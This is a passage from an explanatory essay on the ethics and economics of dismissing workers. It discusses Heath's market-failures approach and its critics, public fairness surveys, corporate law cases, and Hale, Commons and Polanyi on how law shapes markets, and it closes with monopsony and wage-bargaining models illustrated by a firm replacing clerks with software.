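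How the firm carries out the dismissal is a separate moral question. Suppose it decides in January to replace the clerks in December, and keeps this secret so that they won't leave early. In June a clerk turns down a job at $45,000, and in December she has to take one at $30,000. The firm has profited from her ignorance, so Heath's reason why firms should tell customers about defects applies equally to telling her about the dismissal.

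A firm behaves opportunistically if it keeps salaries low for years by hinting that jobs are secure, then dismisses people once the hint has served its purpose. Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued in 1988 that some hostile takeovers make money by breaking implicit promises like this. Heath also thinks firms should act as though markets were perfectly competitive, so the only large employer in a town should not use the dismissals to frighten the remaining staff into accepting less than a competitive wage, or lobby against a notice law that gives workers information they need.

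A firm that did all this would still owe the clerks nothing more than what it had promised or led them to expect. So under Heath's approach, many ways of dismissing people are wrong, but the dismissal itself is not, however much it harms them.

### Harm, imperfect markets and equality

Endörfer and Larue think this permits too much even when markets are perfect. They imagine that Ann grows red apples and has no savings, while Bob grows a new blue variety. Blue apples become fashionable, the price of red ones collapses, and Ann starves. There has been no market failure. Blue apples also cost so much more that customers end up no better off, so nobody can defend Ann's death by appealing to greater efficiency.

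Heath accepts that competition harms losers but thinks the benefits of the whole practice outweigh that harm. He also points out that the state could redistribute money to people like Ann. Endörfer and Larue reply that Bob might then lose more in tax than he gains from the market, in which case Heath could no longer say that markets benefit everyone.

The example shows that Ann has a claim to help, but it is less clear that Bob or his customers did anything wrong by trading. None of them controls the price of red apples. The case against an employer is stronger, because the firm decides which clerks lose their jobs, knows who they are and may be able to prevent the worst harm cheaply. Endörfer and Larue suggest that firms should not discriminate and should not exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. As worded, these conditions would not help Ann, whose loss involves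 no market failure, or most dismissed workers.

Heath's duties face a different problem in imperfect markets. Steinberg (2017) argues in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World* that when some conditions for efficiency fail, satisfying as many of the others as possible does not produce the most efficient result. Economists call this the theory of the second best.

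Suppose a monopolist makes a product for $10 a unit and sells 100 units at $14, and each unit causes $5 of smoke damage that the firm cannot prevent. If it charged the competitive price of $10, it would sell 200 units. The extra 100 units would be worth about $12 each to their buyers, or $200 more in total than they cost to make, but they would cause another $500 of damage. Charging the competitive price would therefore make society $300 worse off.

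Steinberg concludes that Heath's approach offers managers no substantive guidance. That seems too strong. The theory shows that correcting one failure can make matters worse, not that it usually does, and it is hard to think of a hidden benefit that would justify deceiving the clerk who turned down a better job. The objection also doesn't help managers who want a moral licence for profit-seeking. According to Jeffrey Moriarty, whom Endörfer and Larue cite, real markets are so imperfect that appeals to Pareto efficiency do not justify Heath's rules. But if that is so, efficiency can't easily justify the profit-seeking those rules limit.

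Endörfer and Larue add that managers often can't tell when they are exploiting a market failure. Local people might accept some river pollution in return for cheaper goods, so the best amount may not be zero, but a factory cannot know how much they would accept. Managers who replace the clerks face similar uncertainty, because whether society gains depends on what work the clerks find next. Heath could require only that each exchange benefit both parties, but that would allow a monopolist to overcharge, since its customers still prefer buying to going without.

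Other critics accept that efficiency matters but deny that it is the whole of business ethics. Cohen and Peterson (2019), in *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath’s Market Failures Approach*, argue that satisfying consumers' preferences is one good consequence among others, and that managers must weigh it against competing moral considerations. Maguire (2022), in *Efficient Markets and Alienation*, thinks that a commitment to profitability prevents people from caring about one another at work, because caring about someone partly means treating their needs as a reason in themselves, and a manager committed to profit has to set that reason aside. He regards this as a serious drawback of markets but does not conclude that societies should abolish them, since nobody yet knows what would work better.

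Abraham Singer objects that Heath leaves out equality, and would also give managers duties to reduce political, social and distributive inequalities. Blunden's *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures* (2022) proposes a compromise in which managers have such duties only to the extent that fulfilling them does not reduce efficiency.

This compromise could matter a great deal to the clerks. Making up their lost pay would move money from the firm to people who are probably poorer than its owners, without reducing the total gain. Blunden's version, unlike Heath's, therefore seems to require the payment, provided it does not discourage future hiring. But Blunden's version would not require the firm to keep the clerks instead of using the software, because that would sacrifice the whole $0.8m gain.

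### What people regard as unfair

Surveys offer some evidence about what Friedman called ethical custom. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reports telephone interviews with randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver in 1984 and 1985. Interviewers described something a firm had done and asked whether it was fair. They asked different people contrasting versions of a question, so nobody could adjust one answer to match another. Each question in the table had about 95 to 195 respondents.

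| What the firm or landlord does | Called it unfair |
|---|---|
| Cuts an employee's pay from $9 to $7 an hour because others nearby now work for $7 | 83% |
| Pays $7 to a new employee who replaces one on $9 | 27% |
| Cuts pay by 5% amid high unemployment, while making money | 77% |
| Makes the same cut while losing money | 32% |
| Cuts pay by 7% when there is no inflation | 62% |
| Raises pay by only 5% when inflation is 12% | 22% |
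| Raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm | 82% |
| Raises the price of lettuce by 30 cents after paying 30 cents more for it | 21% |
| Raises a tenant's rent after learning that the tenant has a new job nearby | 91% |

Kahneman and colleagues explained these answers with a principle of dual entitlement. Customers and employees are entitled to the terms they are used to, and the firm is entitled to its usual profit. A firm may protect that profit at other people's expense, but it may not increase it by imposing a loss on them. Economists often treat price changes that balance supply and demand as morally neutral and "as natural as water finding its level", but most of the public evidently does not.

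The question closest to a mass dismissal concerned a gardener who pays two workers $7 an hour and learns that equally good workers would accept $6. When his business was doing badly, 67% of respondents said it was fair to replace the workers or bargain down their pay. When it was doing well, 25% did. This suggests that many people would disapprove of a profitable firm replacing staff to save money, though they might view machines differently from cheaper workers. About half of respondents thought it fair for a table-maker to keep the whole saving when its costs fell. Software that replaces clerks both lowers costs and imposes a loss on employees, so dual entitlement alone doesn't settle whether replacing them is fair.

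The researchers thought that people accept familiar terms because they are normal, not necessarily because they are just, and did not claim that the public's judgements were correct. Some of the answers are hard to defend. A 7% pay cut without inflation reduces what a worker can buy by about as much as a 5% rise with 12% inflation, but far more people objected to the cut. A manager can reasonably argue that the public is wrong about a particular practice. But a manager who relies on Friedman has less room to argue this, because Friedman held that executives must follow custom as well as the law.

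Custom can change, and in the 1990s many writers thought employees had come to accept less loyalty and more market pressure. Charness and Levine (2002), in *Changes in the employment contract?*, tested this by repeating the pay questions in Toronto and Vancouver in 1997, and then in Silicon Valley. They found no consistent trend. The share of Canadians who thought it unfair to cut a current worker's pay because of high unemployment fell by 20 percentage points to 63%, but the share who objected to a 7% cut without inflation rose by 14 points to 76%. They had expected more sympathy for employers in Silicon Valley, but the answers there were similar.

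The findings on prices have held up outside Canada. *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* (2019) describes two studies. One compared 391 Russians with 361 Americans, and both groups disliked price rises that increased a firm's markup. The other surveyed 307 Dutch people, who accepted price rises that followed higher costs but not those that followed higher demand.

More recent research has concentrated on what people do when they feel unfairly treated. In *A Field Experiment on the Behavioral Response to Wage Cuts*, Chen and Horton found that workers in an online labour market, where jobs are short and employers usually anonymous, quit when employers proposed to pay them less. A reasonable explanation for the cut made them more willing to stay. In 2026 Fehr and Wu reviewed many such studies in *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations* and concluded that resentment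 over pay affects effort, cooperation and staff turnover. A lawful pay cut may therefore be unprofitable. But this gives firms a reason to be fair only to people who can retaliate, which clerks who have already left the firm mostly can't do.

### What company law requires

Executives sometimes say they would like to be more generous but have a legal duty to maximise profit. They usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued after Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends even though the company had a surplus of more than $100m. Ford planned to expand production and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, and said he wanted to employ more people and spread the benefits of industry.

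The court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered Ford to pay a dividend of about $19m. But it refused to stop the company's expansion, saying that judges are not business experts. Even in the case people most often cite for a duty to maximise profit, the judges left production and prices to management.

American courts have since usually deferred to directors under the business judgment rule. If directors have informed themselves, have no personal conflict of interest and act in good faith, courts presume they are serving the company and do not ask whether another decision would have earned more. In 1968 an Illinois court dismissed a shareholder's complaint that the Chicago Cubs were losing money by refusing to install lights for night games. The team's president reportedly thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the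 neighbourhood. The court noted that a decline in the neighbourhood might eventually hurt the team.

A board that kept the 40 clerks for a year to retrain them could easily give a similar reason, such as protecting morale or its reputation as an employer. A shareholder who sued would probably lose, even if the board could not prove that the plan would pay for itself. The law lets directors be much more generous than many of them claim it does, as long as they can connect their decision to the company's long-term interests.

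Directors get into legal trouble when they openly deny that a decision serves shareholder value. *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware case, concerned Craigslist, a classified-advertising company that charged for very few of its listings. eBay owned 28.4% of the company. The two controlling shareholders, who were also directors, adopted a takeover defence to preserve Craigslist's community-minded culture, even after their deaths. The court held that directors of a for-profit corporation may not deliberately give up shareholder value to serve other people. It struck down the defence but did not order Craigslist to charge more for advertisements.

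Owners who want a different duty can choose one. Maryland created the benefit corporation in 2010, and Delaware created its own version in 2013. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Such a board could keep the clerks, or pay them more than the law requires, without having to argue that shareholders would eventually gain. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so a clerk who thinks the directors ignored her interests cannot sue them for breaching it.

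## The argument that law makes the market

In the 1920s several American lawyers and economists argued that leaving a decision to the market doesn't keep the state out of it, because every sale and every job depends on legal rules about who owns what and which promises count. On this view, a government that declines to pass a new dismissal law has kept its old one. A firm that replaces 40 clerks with software is also relying on the state, since the police would remove any dismissed clerk who tried to return to work.

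Mill had already said that distribution depends on human institutions. These writers added that institutions affect distribution by determining what people can threaten to withhold from one another.

### Hale on property and threats

Robert Hale trained as a lawyer and an economist and taught both subjects at Columbia University. His *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) reviewed a textbook by Thomas Nixon Carver, the economist who had objected to Clark's defence of income from property. Carver thought the government should stop people from compelling one another and otherwise leave industry mostly alone. Hale replied that the economy Carver described was full of compulsion, much of it by property owners with the state's help.

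His argument begins with what a government does when it protects property. The law forbids even peaceful use of property without the owner's permission, although Carver said that the government only prevents people from using force against owners. If someone walks quietly into an idle factory and starts a machine, the police will remove him even though he has attacked nobody.

Property law forbids people to use a thing without its owner's permission, so the owner can charge for permission. People pay five cents for a bag of peanuts because the law otherwise forbids them to eat it. They can go without peanuts, but a person who owns nothing still has to eat. All the food that exists belongs to owners, who want money for it. He can't grow his own, because the land belongs to somebody, and he can't make goods to sell, because the equipment does too. Unless someone supports him, he has to work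 for an owner, though he may be able to choose which one.

Workers and customers can also make threats. An employer who gets no labour or no sales is in trouble, so he pays more than he would like. Hale contrasted this with a slave owner, who provides food because hungry people work badly. An employer who pays more than subsistence because his workers might leave is giving in to their will. Hale concluded that "income is the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons".

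Clark treated the marginal product, the employer's loss when one worker leaves, as that worker's contribution, but Hale treated it as a measure of the damage the worker can threaten to do. Hale's reading explains why both people lifting the $10 crate have bargaining power, without implying that each produced $10.

A strike and a dismissal are then similar acts, since each side withholds something the other needs until it gets better terms. A firm needs the law to keep dismissed workers out of its building, but workers can stop working without any law, as Hale recognised. The law still determines what they risk by stopping together. In England, the Combination Acts made it a crime for workers to join forces for higher wages until Parliament repealed them in 1824.

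Hale did not think all this pressure was wrong. He wrote that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it", and complained that people argue in a circle, calling some form of pressure coercive because they dislike it and then condemning it because it is coercive. Samuels (1973), in *The Economy as a System of Power and Its Legal Bases*, confirms that Hale meant the word neutrally but warns that hardly anyone can use it without emotion.

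### One wage bargain under two rules

Suppose that, before the software exists, one of the clerks earns $50,000 a year. Her work is worth $60,000 to the firm, and her best alternative is a job at $30,000. The firm finds an equally good clerk who would do her job for $45,000, and asks her to accept a cut to that amount.

| | Firm may dismiss her for any reason | Firm needs a good reason, and refusing a pay cut is not one |
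|---|---|---|
| If she refuses the cut | She takes the $30,000 job and the firm hires the other clerk | She stays on $50,000 |
| Her best choice | Accept | Refuse |
| Her pay | $45,000 | $50,000 |
| Firm's gain on her work | $15,000 | $10,000 |

Only the law differs between the two columns. Her skill, the value of her work and the number of people who want her job are the same. Under the first rule the firm can use its property rights to shut her out, and under the second she can ask a court to keep her on the payroll, so both rules rely on state power. The second rule also harms the other clerk, who would have liked the job at $45,000.

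Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, but since 1987 Montana has required good cause after a probationary period. American courts adopted the usual rule, dismissal at will, mainly in the late nineteenth century. English judges used to presume that a hiring with no stated length lasted a year.

The example also shows the limits of Hale's argument, which explains how the gains from a job are divided but does much less to explain their size. If several other firms would pay the clerk $50,000, she can refuse the cut under either rule, so dismissal law matters most to workers with poor alternatives. No rule can make it profitable to employ her at $61,000 while her work is worth $60,000, and a firm that expected to be stuck with such a wage would avoid hiring the next clerk.

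### Commons and the switchman's job

John R. Commons, a University of Wisconsin economist who had helped draft the state's laws, reached similar conclusions by reading court decisions. In *Legal Foundations of Capitalism* (1924), he argued that the meaning of property had changed as people came to live by buying and selling. A family that consumes what it grows mainly needs others to leave its land alone, while a railway company makes money because other people need the railway and have to meet the owners' terms. He described economic power as "simply power to withhold from others what they need".

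Commons described ordinary employment as a relation of "liberty and exposure". The worker is free to quit and the employer is free to dismiss, so each is exposed to a loss if the other ends the relation. In effect, they renew their bargain continuously. Both have the same legal freedom, but the risk they face varies with the labour market. Commons observed that people work more energetically in hard times because other jobs are scarce.

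One of his cases shows the law changing the terms of an actual job. Kansas had banned companies from requiring employees to stay out of unions. A railway superintendent named Coppage nevertheless told Hedges, a switchman, to leave his union or lose his job. Hedges refused because leaving would have cost him $1,500 in insurance benefits, and Coppage dismissed him. In 1915 the US Supreme Court struck down the Kansas law. The majority held that Hedges had made a free choice, and that private property inevitably produces "inequalities of fortune" between people who bargain.

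Commons objected that the judges had treated the dispute as one between two individuals, Hedges and Coppage, when the real employer was an association of owners that might control twenty thousand jobs. The law allowed those owners to act as one person, limited their liability, and let their company outlive them. Kansas wanted to protect an association of workers as well. The Court was right that private property brings inequality, but that does not settle which bargains a state should enforce. By 1935 Congress had banned dismissals like this one on the railways and in most of private industry, and privately owned companies continued to operate in both.

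### Polanyi and the Poor Law

Hale and Commons studied markets that already existed. Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944) makes the historical claim that the state deliberately created the free labour market. In Polanyi's phrase, "laissez-faire was planned; planning was not".

His main English evidence is the reform of poor relief. In May 1795, when bread was expensive, magistrates met in Speenhamland, Berkshire, and agreed to top up low incomes. When a gallon loaf cost one shilling, a labourer was to have three shillings a week, plus one shilling and sixpence for his wife and for each other member of his family. A man with a wife and two children was guaranteed seven shillings and sixpence. If he earned five shillings, the parish added two and sixpence. If his employer cut his wage to four, the parish made up the lost shilling.

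Polanyi thought that this system spread over most of the countryside and prevented a competitive labour market. Employers could cut wages at the parish's expense, and labourers had little reason to work well. In 1834 Parliament passed the Poor Law Amendment Act, which cut relief outside the workhouse and put local officials under a central authority. Polanyi dated industrial capitalism from this Act. He pointed out that people who wanted less government had to set up a large bureaucracy to get it.

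The second half of his phrase refers to the restrictions that followed. Within a few decades Parliament had legislated on child labour in mines, food inspection and compensation for injured workers. Polanyi denied that socialists were behind these laws, since most sponsors supported laissez-faire and were dealing with one practical problem at a time. Prussia, Austria and France passed similar laws under very different governments.

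Historians have since undermined much of the story about poor relief. Hodgson (2016), in *The Muddled Mystique of Karl Polanyi*, cites research showing that the Speenhamland system was not widespread and did not generally depress wages. Gregory Clark and Marianne Page (2019), in *Welfare reform, 1834*, used the large differences between local rules before 1834 to estimate the social effects of generous relief. They found no evidence of the harms that economists of the time had alleged. Polanyi had largely believed those economists, although he hated their remedy. If relief did little damage to the labour market, cutting it can't have created that market.

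But the Act had serious effects. Green, Geisler Mesevage and colleagues, in *The New Poor Law and the Health of the Population*, estimate that the cuts raised mortality among children aged one to four by 8–10% and lowered rural life expectancy at birth by 2–4%. This evidence fits Hale's theory better than Polanyi's. In 1834 Parliament made life much worse for families that could not support themselves in the labour market, but it did not create that market.

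### Markets that nobody planned

Friedrich Hayek's main reply to arguments like Polanyi's was that people can create an order without designing it. He compared this to how a footpath forms. The first people to cross rough country each pick their own way, later walkers find it easier to follow existing tracks, and eventually there is a path that nobody planned. Hayek thought that language, money and much of the law had developed like this. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), he argued that common-law judges had mostly tried to state rules that people already relied on, rather than to steer the economy.

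If Hayek is right, a rule can be man-made without being anybody's policy. He also warned that changing a rule that has developed over centuries can do unexpected damage, because the rule may serve purposes that no legislator knows about. But if a parliament is able to change a rule, considers doing so and keeps it, it has made a choice, however the rule began.

Hayek accepted that inherited law sometimes needs correcting. One of his examples was the law of master and servant, which he thought had largely reflected the views of masters because the judges came from the same class. He therefore gives less support to traditional dismissal law than his general argument suggests.

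There is also good evidence of markets long before the modern state. Around 1900 BC, merchants from the city of Assur sold tin and textiles in what is now Turkey, and their clay tablets record prices that rose and fell. In England, so many people died in the plague of 1348–49 that the surviving labourers could demand much higher pay, and in 1351 Parliament ordered them to accept the old rates. England therefore evidently had a labour market almost five centuries before the date Polanyi gives for its creation. Hodgson likewise thinks that Polanyi underestimated early wage labour, and cites work by Deirdre McCloskey and others on the prominence of markets before the eighteenth century.

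This evidence refutes Polanyi's dates but does not show that markets can do without rules. The merchants of Assur had an assembly that settled their disputes. Other traders have relied on reputation, refusing to deal with anyone known to cheat. The claim that no market exists before law is false if "law" means the statutes of a modern state, but much more plausible if it includes customs that a community enforces. Modern labour markets need more than custom because they involve limited companies and pensions, which reputation within a village could not define.

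Hodgson criticises Polanyi for paying too little attention to the law's role in making markets. Polanyi wrote that a market system must run without outside interference, but also that officials had to watch it constantly to keep it running. Hodgson considers the second claim correct and the first a mistake that Polanyi shared with extreme free-marketeers. In his view, the state helps to constitute modern markets through property, contracts and courts. He still thinks a complex economy needs extensive markets, so accepting that law makes the market doesn't require wanting to replace it.

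### Whether Hale's "coercion" covers too much

Hale's argument has become popular again, particularly in the law and political economy movement, which a group of American legal scholars founded in the late 2010s. In a 2020 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, Jedediah Britton-Purdy and three colleagues complained that law schools had come to teach subjects such as contract and property mainly as questions of efficiency, and had left equality to constitutional law, which largely ignored economic power. They want lawyers to ask who gains power from each economic rule. This directly challenges the view that legal rules should be efficient and leave redistribution to taxes. Some conservatives also cite Hale, including the journalist Sohrab Ahmari, who has compared private economic power to tyranny.

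In *Are markets coercive?* (2026), the philosopher Matt Zwolinski argues that Hale can't support such criticism. Hale calls property coercive because it lets owners exclude other people with the state's backing. But people have the same kind of right over their own bodies. Someone who refuses to donate a kidney withholds what a dying patient needs, and the police would stop the patient from taking it. By Hale's reasoning, the person who refuses is coercing the patient. Calling an employer coercive is then no criticism, because the word applies both to the worst employer and to someone who keeps their own kidney.

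Zwolinski avoids Nozick's view of free choice because it assumes that existing property rights are just, which is often the point in dispute. He accepts that markets involve coercion in Hale's sense and proposes to judge its seriousness by how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain, and how directly one person controls another. He regards a company town as worrying and a competitive market with a decent safety net as usually acceptable. Even Hayek accepted that a sole employer could have coercive power over workers who had nowhere else to go.

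The objection succeeds against anyone who moves straight from "markets are coercive" to "markets are unjust". It is weaker against Hale, who rejected that inference. He was mostly answering people who opposed new laws because laws are coercive, and to answer them he only had to show that the old laws are coercive too. He also thought societies could be compared by how much power people actually have to do what they want. Traffic police, for example, restrict drivers but make it easier for everyone to get around. Hale thought a change in who controls industry might similarly increase or reduce people's power, even if the amount of legal constraint stayed the same.

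Zwolinski's test is still the more useful one for judging a particular dismissal. The firm has the same legal right to dismiss either clerk, but the clerk whose only other offer is $30,000 is under serious pressure to accept the pay cut, while one with several offers at $50,000 is under hardly any.

### What follows if the rules are chosen

If Hale is right, "leave it to the market" means "keep the present rules", and people who say it need to defend those rules. Cochrane wants regulators to prove a market failure before they intervene, but dismissal at will is itself a legal rule, so he can't treat it as the absence of regulation. He can still argue that reformers should bear the burden of proof, because people have made plans under the existing law and governments make mistakes. That argument supports keeping whatever law is in place, including strict limits on dismissal in countries that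 already have them.

That law makes the market does not mean that any rule will do, or that the present rules are bad. Hale agreed that many inequalities encourage people to produce things that benefit others, and that some attempts at equality could leave the poor worse off. He also granted that someone could consistently oppose government direction of industry without thinking that markets get everything right. It is enough to believe that officials would do worse. That belief may be true, but it needs evidence about officials, and the claim that markets are natural is not evidence of that kind.

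Hale's argument can also lead people to give the law too much credit. He compared taxes to the change that a streetcar conductor hands out. A conductor who gives one passenger $4.95 and another five cents seems unfair until one learns that the first paid with a five-dollar bill and the second with a dime. Hale thought that a very high tax on a very large income likewise looks less monstrous once people remember that legal arrangements provided the income. He applied this only to income that does not encourage anyone to work or save, such as the rent of city land. Without that restriction, he would have repeated Clark's mistake about the crate. Nobody could earn much without the law, but it doesn't follow that the law produced everything people earn.

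Hale's remarks on expectations bear more directly on the clerks. He noted that people defend property owners on the grounds that the owners bought in good faith and had a right to expect the income. But a worker may have spent years learning a skill or built a life around an ordinary job, and losing either can hurt as much as losing property. The law at the time protected owners against many such losses but workers against hardly any. There may be good reasons for the difference, and Hale doubted that any legal system could protect every expectation at once. Protecting one person's expectations often means disappointing another's, such as those of the clerk who would have worked for $45,000.

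## Economists who treat wages as the outcome of institutions

Hale explained how legal rules give employers and workers bargaining power, but his theory can't predict how much changing a particular rule would affect a clerk's pay. Economists have since built models that can. These economists agree with Clark that no firm will keep paying a worker more than her work is worth. But in their models many wages are possible below that limit, and which one she gets depends partly on social norms and the law.

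### Why the unemployed rarely offer to work for less

Clark assumed that people without work will offer to work for less when wages are too high. The American economist Robert Solow thought this rarely happens. In *On Theories of Unemployment* (1980), he asked an audience of economists to imagine someone of their own standing, at a less desirable department, offering to teach their courses for less money. He assumed they would be surprised, because a code of good behaviour discourages such offers. He was even more surprised that employers so rarely ask for them.

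Solow returned to the subject in *The Labor Market as a Social Institution* (1990), where he explained why an employer might turn away applicants willing to work for less. Once hired, they would "pretty soon supply less than the optimal amount of effort" because they would resent getting less than a fair wage (quoted in Chouliarakis and Correa-López, 2012, *A Fair Wage Model of Unemployment with Inertia in Fairness Perceptions*).

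Chouliarakis and Correa-López cite interviews at 19 American firms in which 79% of managers said workers would think it unfair to use a slack labour market to cut pay. The sample is small, but managers in a later survey of 184 firms also gave fear of reduced effort as a major reason for not cutting pay. Dufwenberg (1999), in *Reciprocity and Wage Undercutting*, suggests that when an employer turns down an outsider who would work for less, staff see this as a kindness and work well in return.

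It is harder to explain why the unemployed don't at least offer to work for less, since they seem to have nothing to lose. Barros (1991) describes Solow's answer, which treats underbidding as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In such a game, each player gains by breaking an agreement once but loses if everyone breaks it.

Suppose the going wage is $20 an hour. Each year a tenth of workers, chosen at random, have no job and get benefits worth $8 an hour. If it became normal for workers to offer to work for less, everyone would find work, but at $9 an hour.

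| An unemployed worker who | Gets this year | Gets on average in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Respects the norm | $8.00 | $18.80 |
| Underbids, after which everyone does | $19.00 | $9.00 |

She gains $11 an hour this year by underbidding but loses $9.80 an hour in every later year, so she is worse off overall by the third year. The same reasoning would support a going wage of $16. The model therefore allows many combinations of pay and unemployment, and Solow thought a country's history determines which one it has.

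The model has two weaknesses. It requires one person's offer to set off general underbidding, which is plausible in a small trade but not in a national labour market. It also requires jobs to rotate. Someone who expects never to get a $20 job again will receive $8 year after year, and would be better off if the norm collapsed and she could earn $9. According to Barros, Solow regarded the model as a metaphor.

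Another, simpler reason for workers to discourage underbidding is that it may not create many jobs. Arthur Pigou believed that a 1% fall in real wages would raise employment by about 4%, so a wage cut of less than 2% would raise employment by 6%. Solow cited a newer estimate of only about 0.5%, at which the same increase would require a 12% cut. Workers as a group would then earn about 7% less in total, even though more of them had jobs.

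Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) explain unemployment without any appeal to fairness. In their model the unemployed would gladly work for less, but firms can't watch everyone, and someone with little to lose from dismissal may not bother to work. Suppose effort costs a worker the equivalent of $1 an hour, a slacker has a one-in-four chance of dismissal, and a dismissed worker falls back on $14 an hour. The firm then has to pay at least $18:

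minimum wage for effort = fallback + cost of effort ÷ chance of dismissal = 14 + 1 ÷ 0.25 = 18

At $16 the firm could easily find staff, but they would gain more by slacking than by working. If new monitoring software raised the chance of catching a slacker to one in two, the firm could pay $16 and still get the same effort. The software would lower pay without changing anyone's productivity.

Hicks thought that ideas about fair pay merely anticipate the effects of supply and demand. That may be right over decades, but it doesn't explain why most people surveyed by Kahneman and colleagues objected to pay cuts that supply and demand would produce. Other economists suggested that people without work are choosing leisure until wages improve. Solow replied that people would then buy more leisure goods in recessions, which they don't.

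Norms like these are not laws of nature, but they are not policy choices either, since no legislature adopted them. They resemble Hayek's footpath. Governments can still make them easier or harder to keep, for example through unemployment benefits, which help people hold out for the usual wage. Sturn's review, *Der Arbeitsmarkt in der ökonomischen Theorie*, quotes Solow's conclusion that attempts to make labour markets more competitive "may be misguided". Workers might resist such attempts and willingly give up some income to avoid that kind of competition.

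### How monopsony holds down both pay and jobs

Employers have monopsony power partly because a new job may mean a longer commute or different childcare, so many workers stay when their pay falls. Economists measure this power by the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, e, which is roughly the percentage of its workforce that a firm would lose by cutting pay by 1%. Under perfect competition e is infinite, but if e is 2, a firm that cuts pay by 10% loses about 20% of its staff.

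A firm that sets pay to maximise its profit, and faces no other constraint, will choose:

wage = marginal product × e ÷ (1 + e)

Suppose each worker adds $25 an hour to a firm's revenue, and that to attract L workers the firm has to pay all of them 5 + L/10 dollars an hour. It can get 100 workers at $15. To get one more, it has to offer $15.10 and give the first 100 workers another 10 cents each. The extra worker therefore costs $25.10 and brings in $25, so the firm stops at 100. At that point e is 1.5, and the formula gives the same wage, 25 × 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = $15.

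If many firms competed for these workers, the wage would rise to $25 and 200 people would have jobs. Monopsony therefore lowers pay and wastes labour, because it excludes 100 people whose work would be worth more than the wage they would accept. This meets Cochrane's condition that regulators identify a market failure before they intervene.

| Legal minimum wage | Workers hired | Wage | Firm's hourly gain before overheads |
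|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $15 | $1,000 |
| $20 | 150 | $20 | $750 |
| $25 | 200 | $25 | $0 |
| $26 | 0 | – | $0 |

A $20 minimum wage raises employment because the firm can no longer keep its existing workers' wages down by hiring fewer people. Hiring the 101st worker now costs $20 instead of $25.10. The firm stops at 150 workers because nobody else will work for $20.

A minimum can also destroy jobs. If the firm in the table has overheads of $800 an hour, a $20 minimum eventually closes it. Even a firm with no overheads won't hire anybody at $26. The drop from 200 workers to none is so sudden only because every worker in the example adds the same amount. Suppose instead that each worker adds 10 cents less than the one before, and the hundredth adds $25. Without a minimum the firm still hires 100 people at $15, and a $20 minimum still raises employment to 150. But a $22 minimum raises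 it only to 130, one of $25 leaves it at 100, and one of $28 cuts it to 70.

A minimum wage reduces employment once it exceeds the value added by the last worker currently employed. In a competitive market the wage already equals that value, so any minimum above the going wage reduces employment. *Monopsony in American Labor Markets* makes the same point about minimums that are too high, and in 1913 Clark had already conceded an exception for workers paid less than they add. Studies of actual minimum wages have to establish which case applies.

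### How much monopsony power employers have

Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, collected 73 studies that estimate e. The median estimate was 1.9, and the middle half ranged from 1.2 to 3.7.

| Elasticity | Wage as a share of marginal product | Wage if the worker adds $25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 55% | $13.64 |
| 1.9 | 66% | $16.38 |
| 3.7 | 79% | $19.68 |
| 9 | 90% | $22.50 |

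These figures probably exaggerate how far employers underpay. One well-known study found an elasticity of 0.1 for nurses at American veterans' hospitals. According to the formula, those hospitals would pay nurses 9% of what they add, which is hard to believe. Workers also take time to leave. Caldwell and colleagues cite research that puts the elasticity at 1 to 2 in the short run but 4 to 6 in the long run. An employer who thinks ahead will care more about the long-run elasticity.

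Caldwell and colleagues also warn that an employer with monopsony power may be unable to use all of it, because a minimum wage may prevent it from cutting pay or because staff may work less hard if their pay falls. Sokolova and Sorensen (2021), in *Monopsony in Labor Markets*, found evidence of such limits in 1,320 estimates from 53 studies. Studies that directly measured how workers respond to pay found much lower elasticities than studies that inferred them from wages, which suggests that institutions restrain employers considerably.

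Monopsony does not fit neatly under either nature or policy. Caldwell and colleagues think its main source is probably that jobs differ in ways workers care about, such as who they work with, and the law doesn't determine those preferences. But laws can make leaving a job easier or harder. A contract that bans a clerk from joining a competitor makes it harder for her to leave, for instance, and so may health insurance that she would lose by changing jobs. The law therefore affects how much of their power employers can use, even where it didn't create that power.

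### Dividing the gain from a job

The monopsony model assumes that the employer names a wage and workers take it or leave it. Other models assume that they bargain. Blanchard, in *Unemployment*, discusses theories in which firms negotiate with the workers they already employ, and unemployment affects pay only by changing what each side could expect elsewhere. The simplest version is:

wage = b + s(p − b)

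Here p is the value of the worker's output, b is her fallback if she leaves, and s is her share of the surplus, p − b. Suppose she produces $30 an hour and her fallback is $14, so the surplus is $16. She earns $18 if she gets a quarter of the surplus and $22 if she gets half, with the same $30 output in both cases.

| Wage when p is $30 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback of $14 | $18 | $22 |
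| Fallback of $18 | $21 | $24 |

Unemployment benefits and public health insurance that doesn't depend on having a job both raise b. So does government spending that keeps unemployment low, because a worker who leaves can find another job sooner. Laws that protect unions and strikes mainly raise s, since workers who can all stop work together are harder to replace. Dismissal law can also raise s. The clerk whose employer wanted to cut her pay got half of a $30,000 surplus if the firm could dismiss her for refusing, and two-thirds if it couldn't.

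Technology can lower a worker's wage even if the firm never installs it. Suppose software could, for $20 an hour, do the job of the worker whose labour is worth $30 an hour to the firm. The firm will no longer pay her more than $20, so they now bargain over a wage between $14 and $20. If they split the difference, she gets $17, down from $22.

The division of the surplus doesn't change output in a job that already exists, but it may affect how many jobs firms create. Suppose a firm has to buy equipment before it can hire anyone, and the equipment costs $10 per hour worked. The firm will create the job if it expects to keep $12 of each hour's output, but not if it expects to keep $8. Mill's distinction between production and distribution has the same limit, because how output is divided may affect how much is produced.

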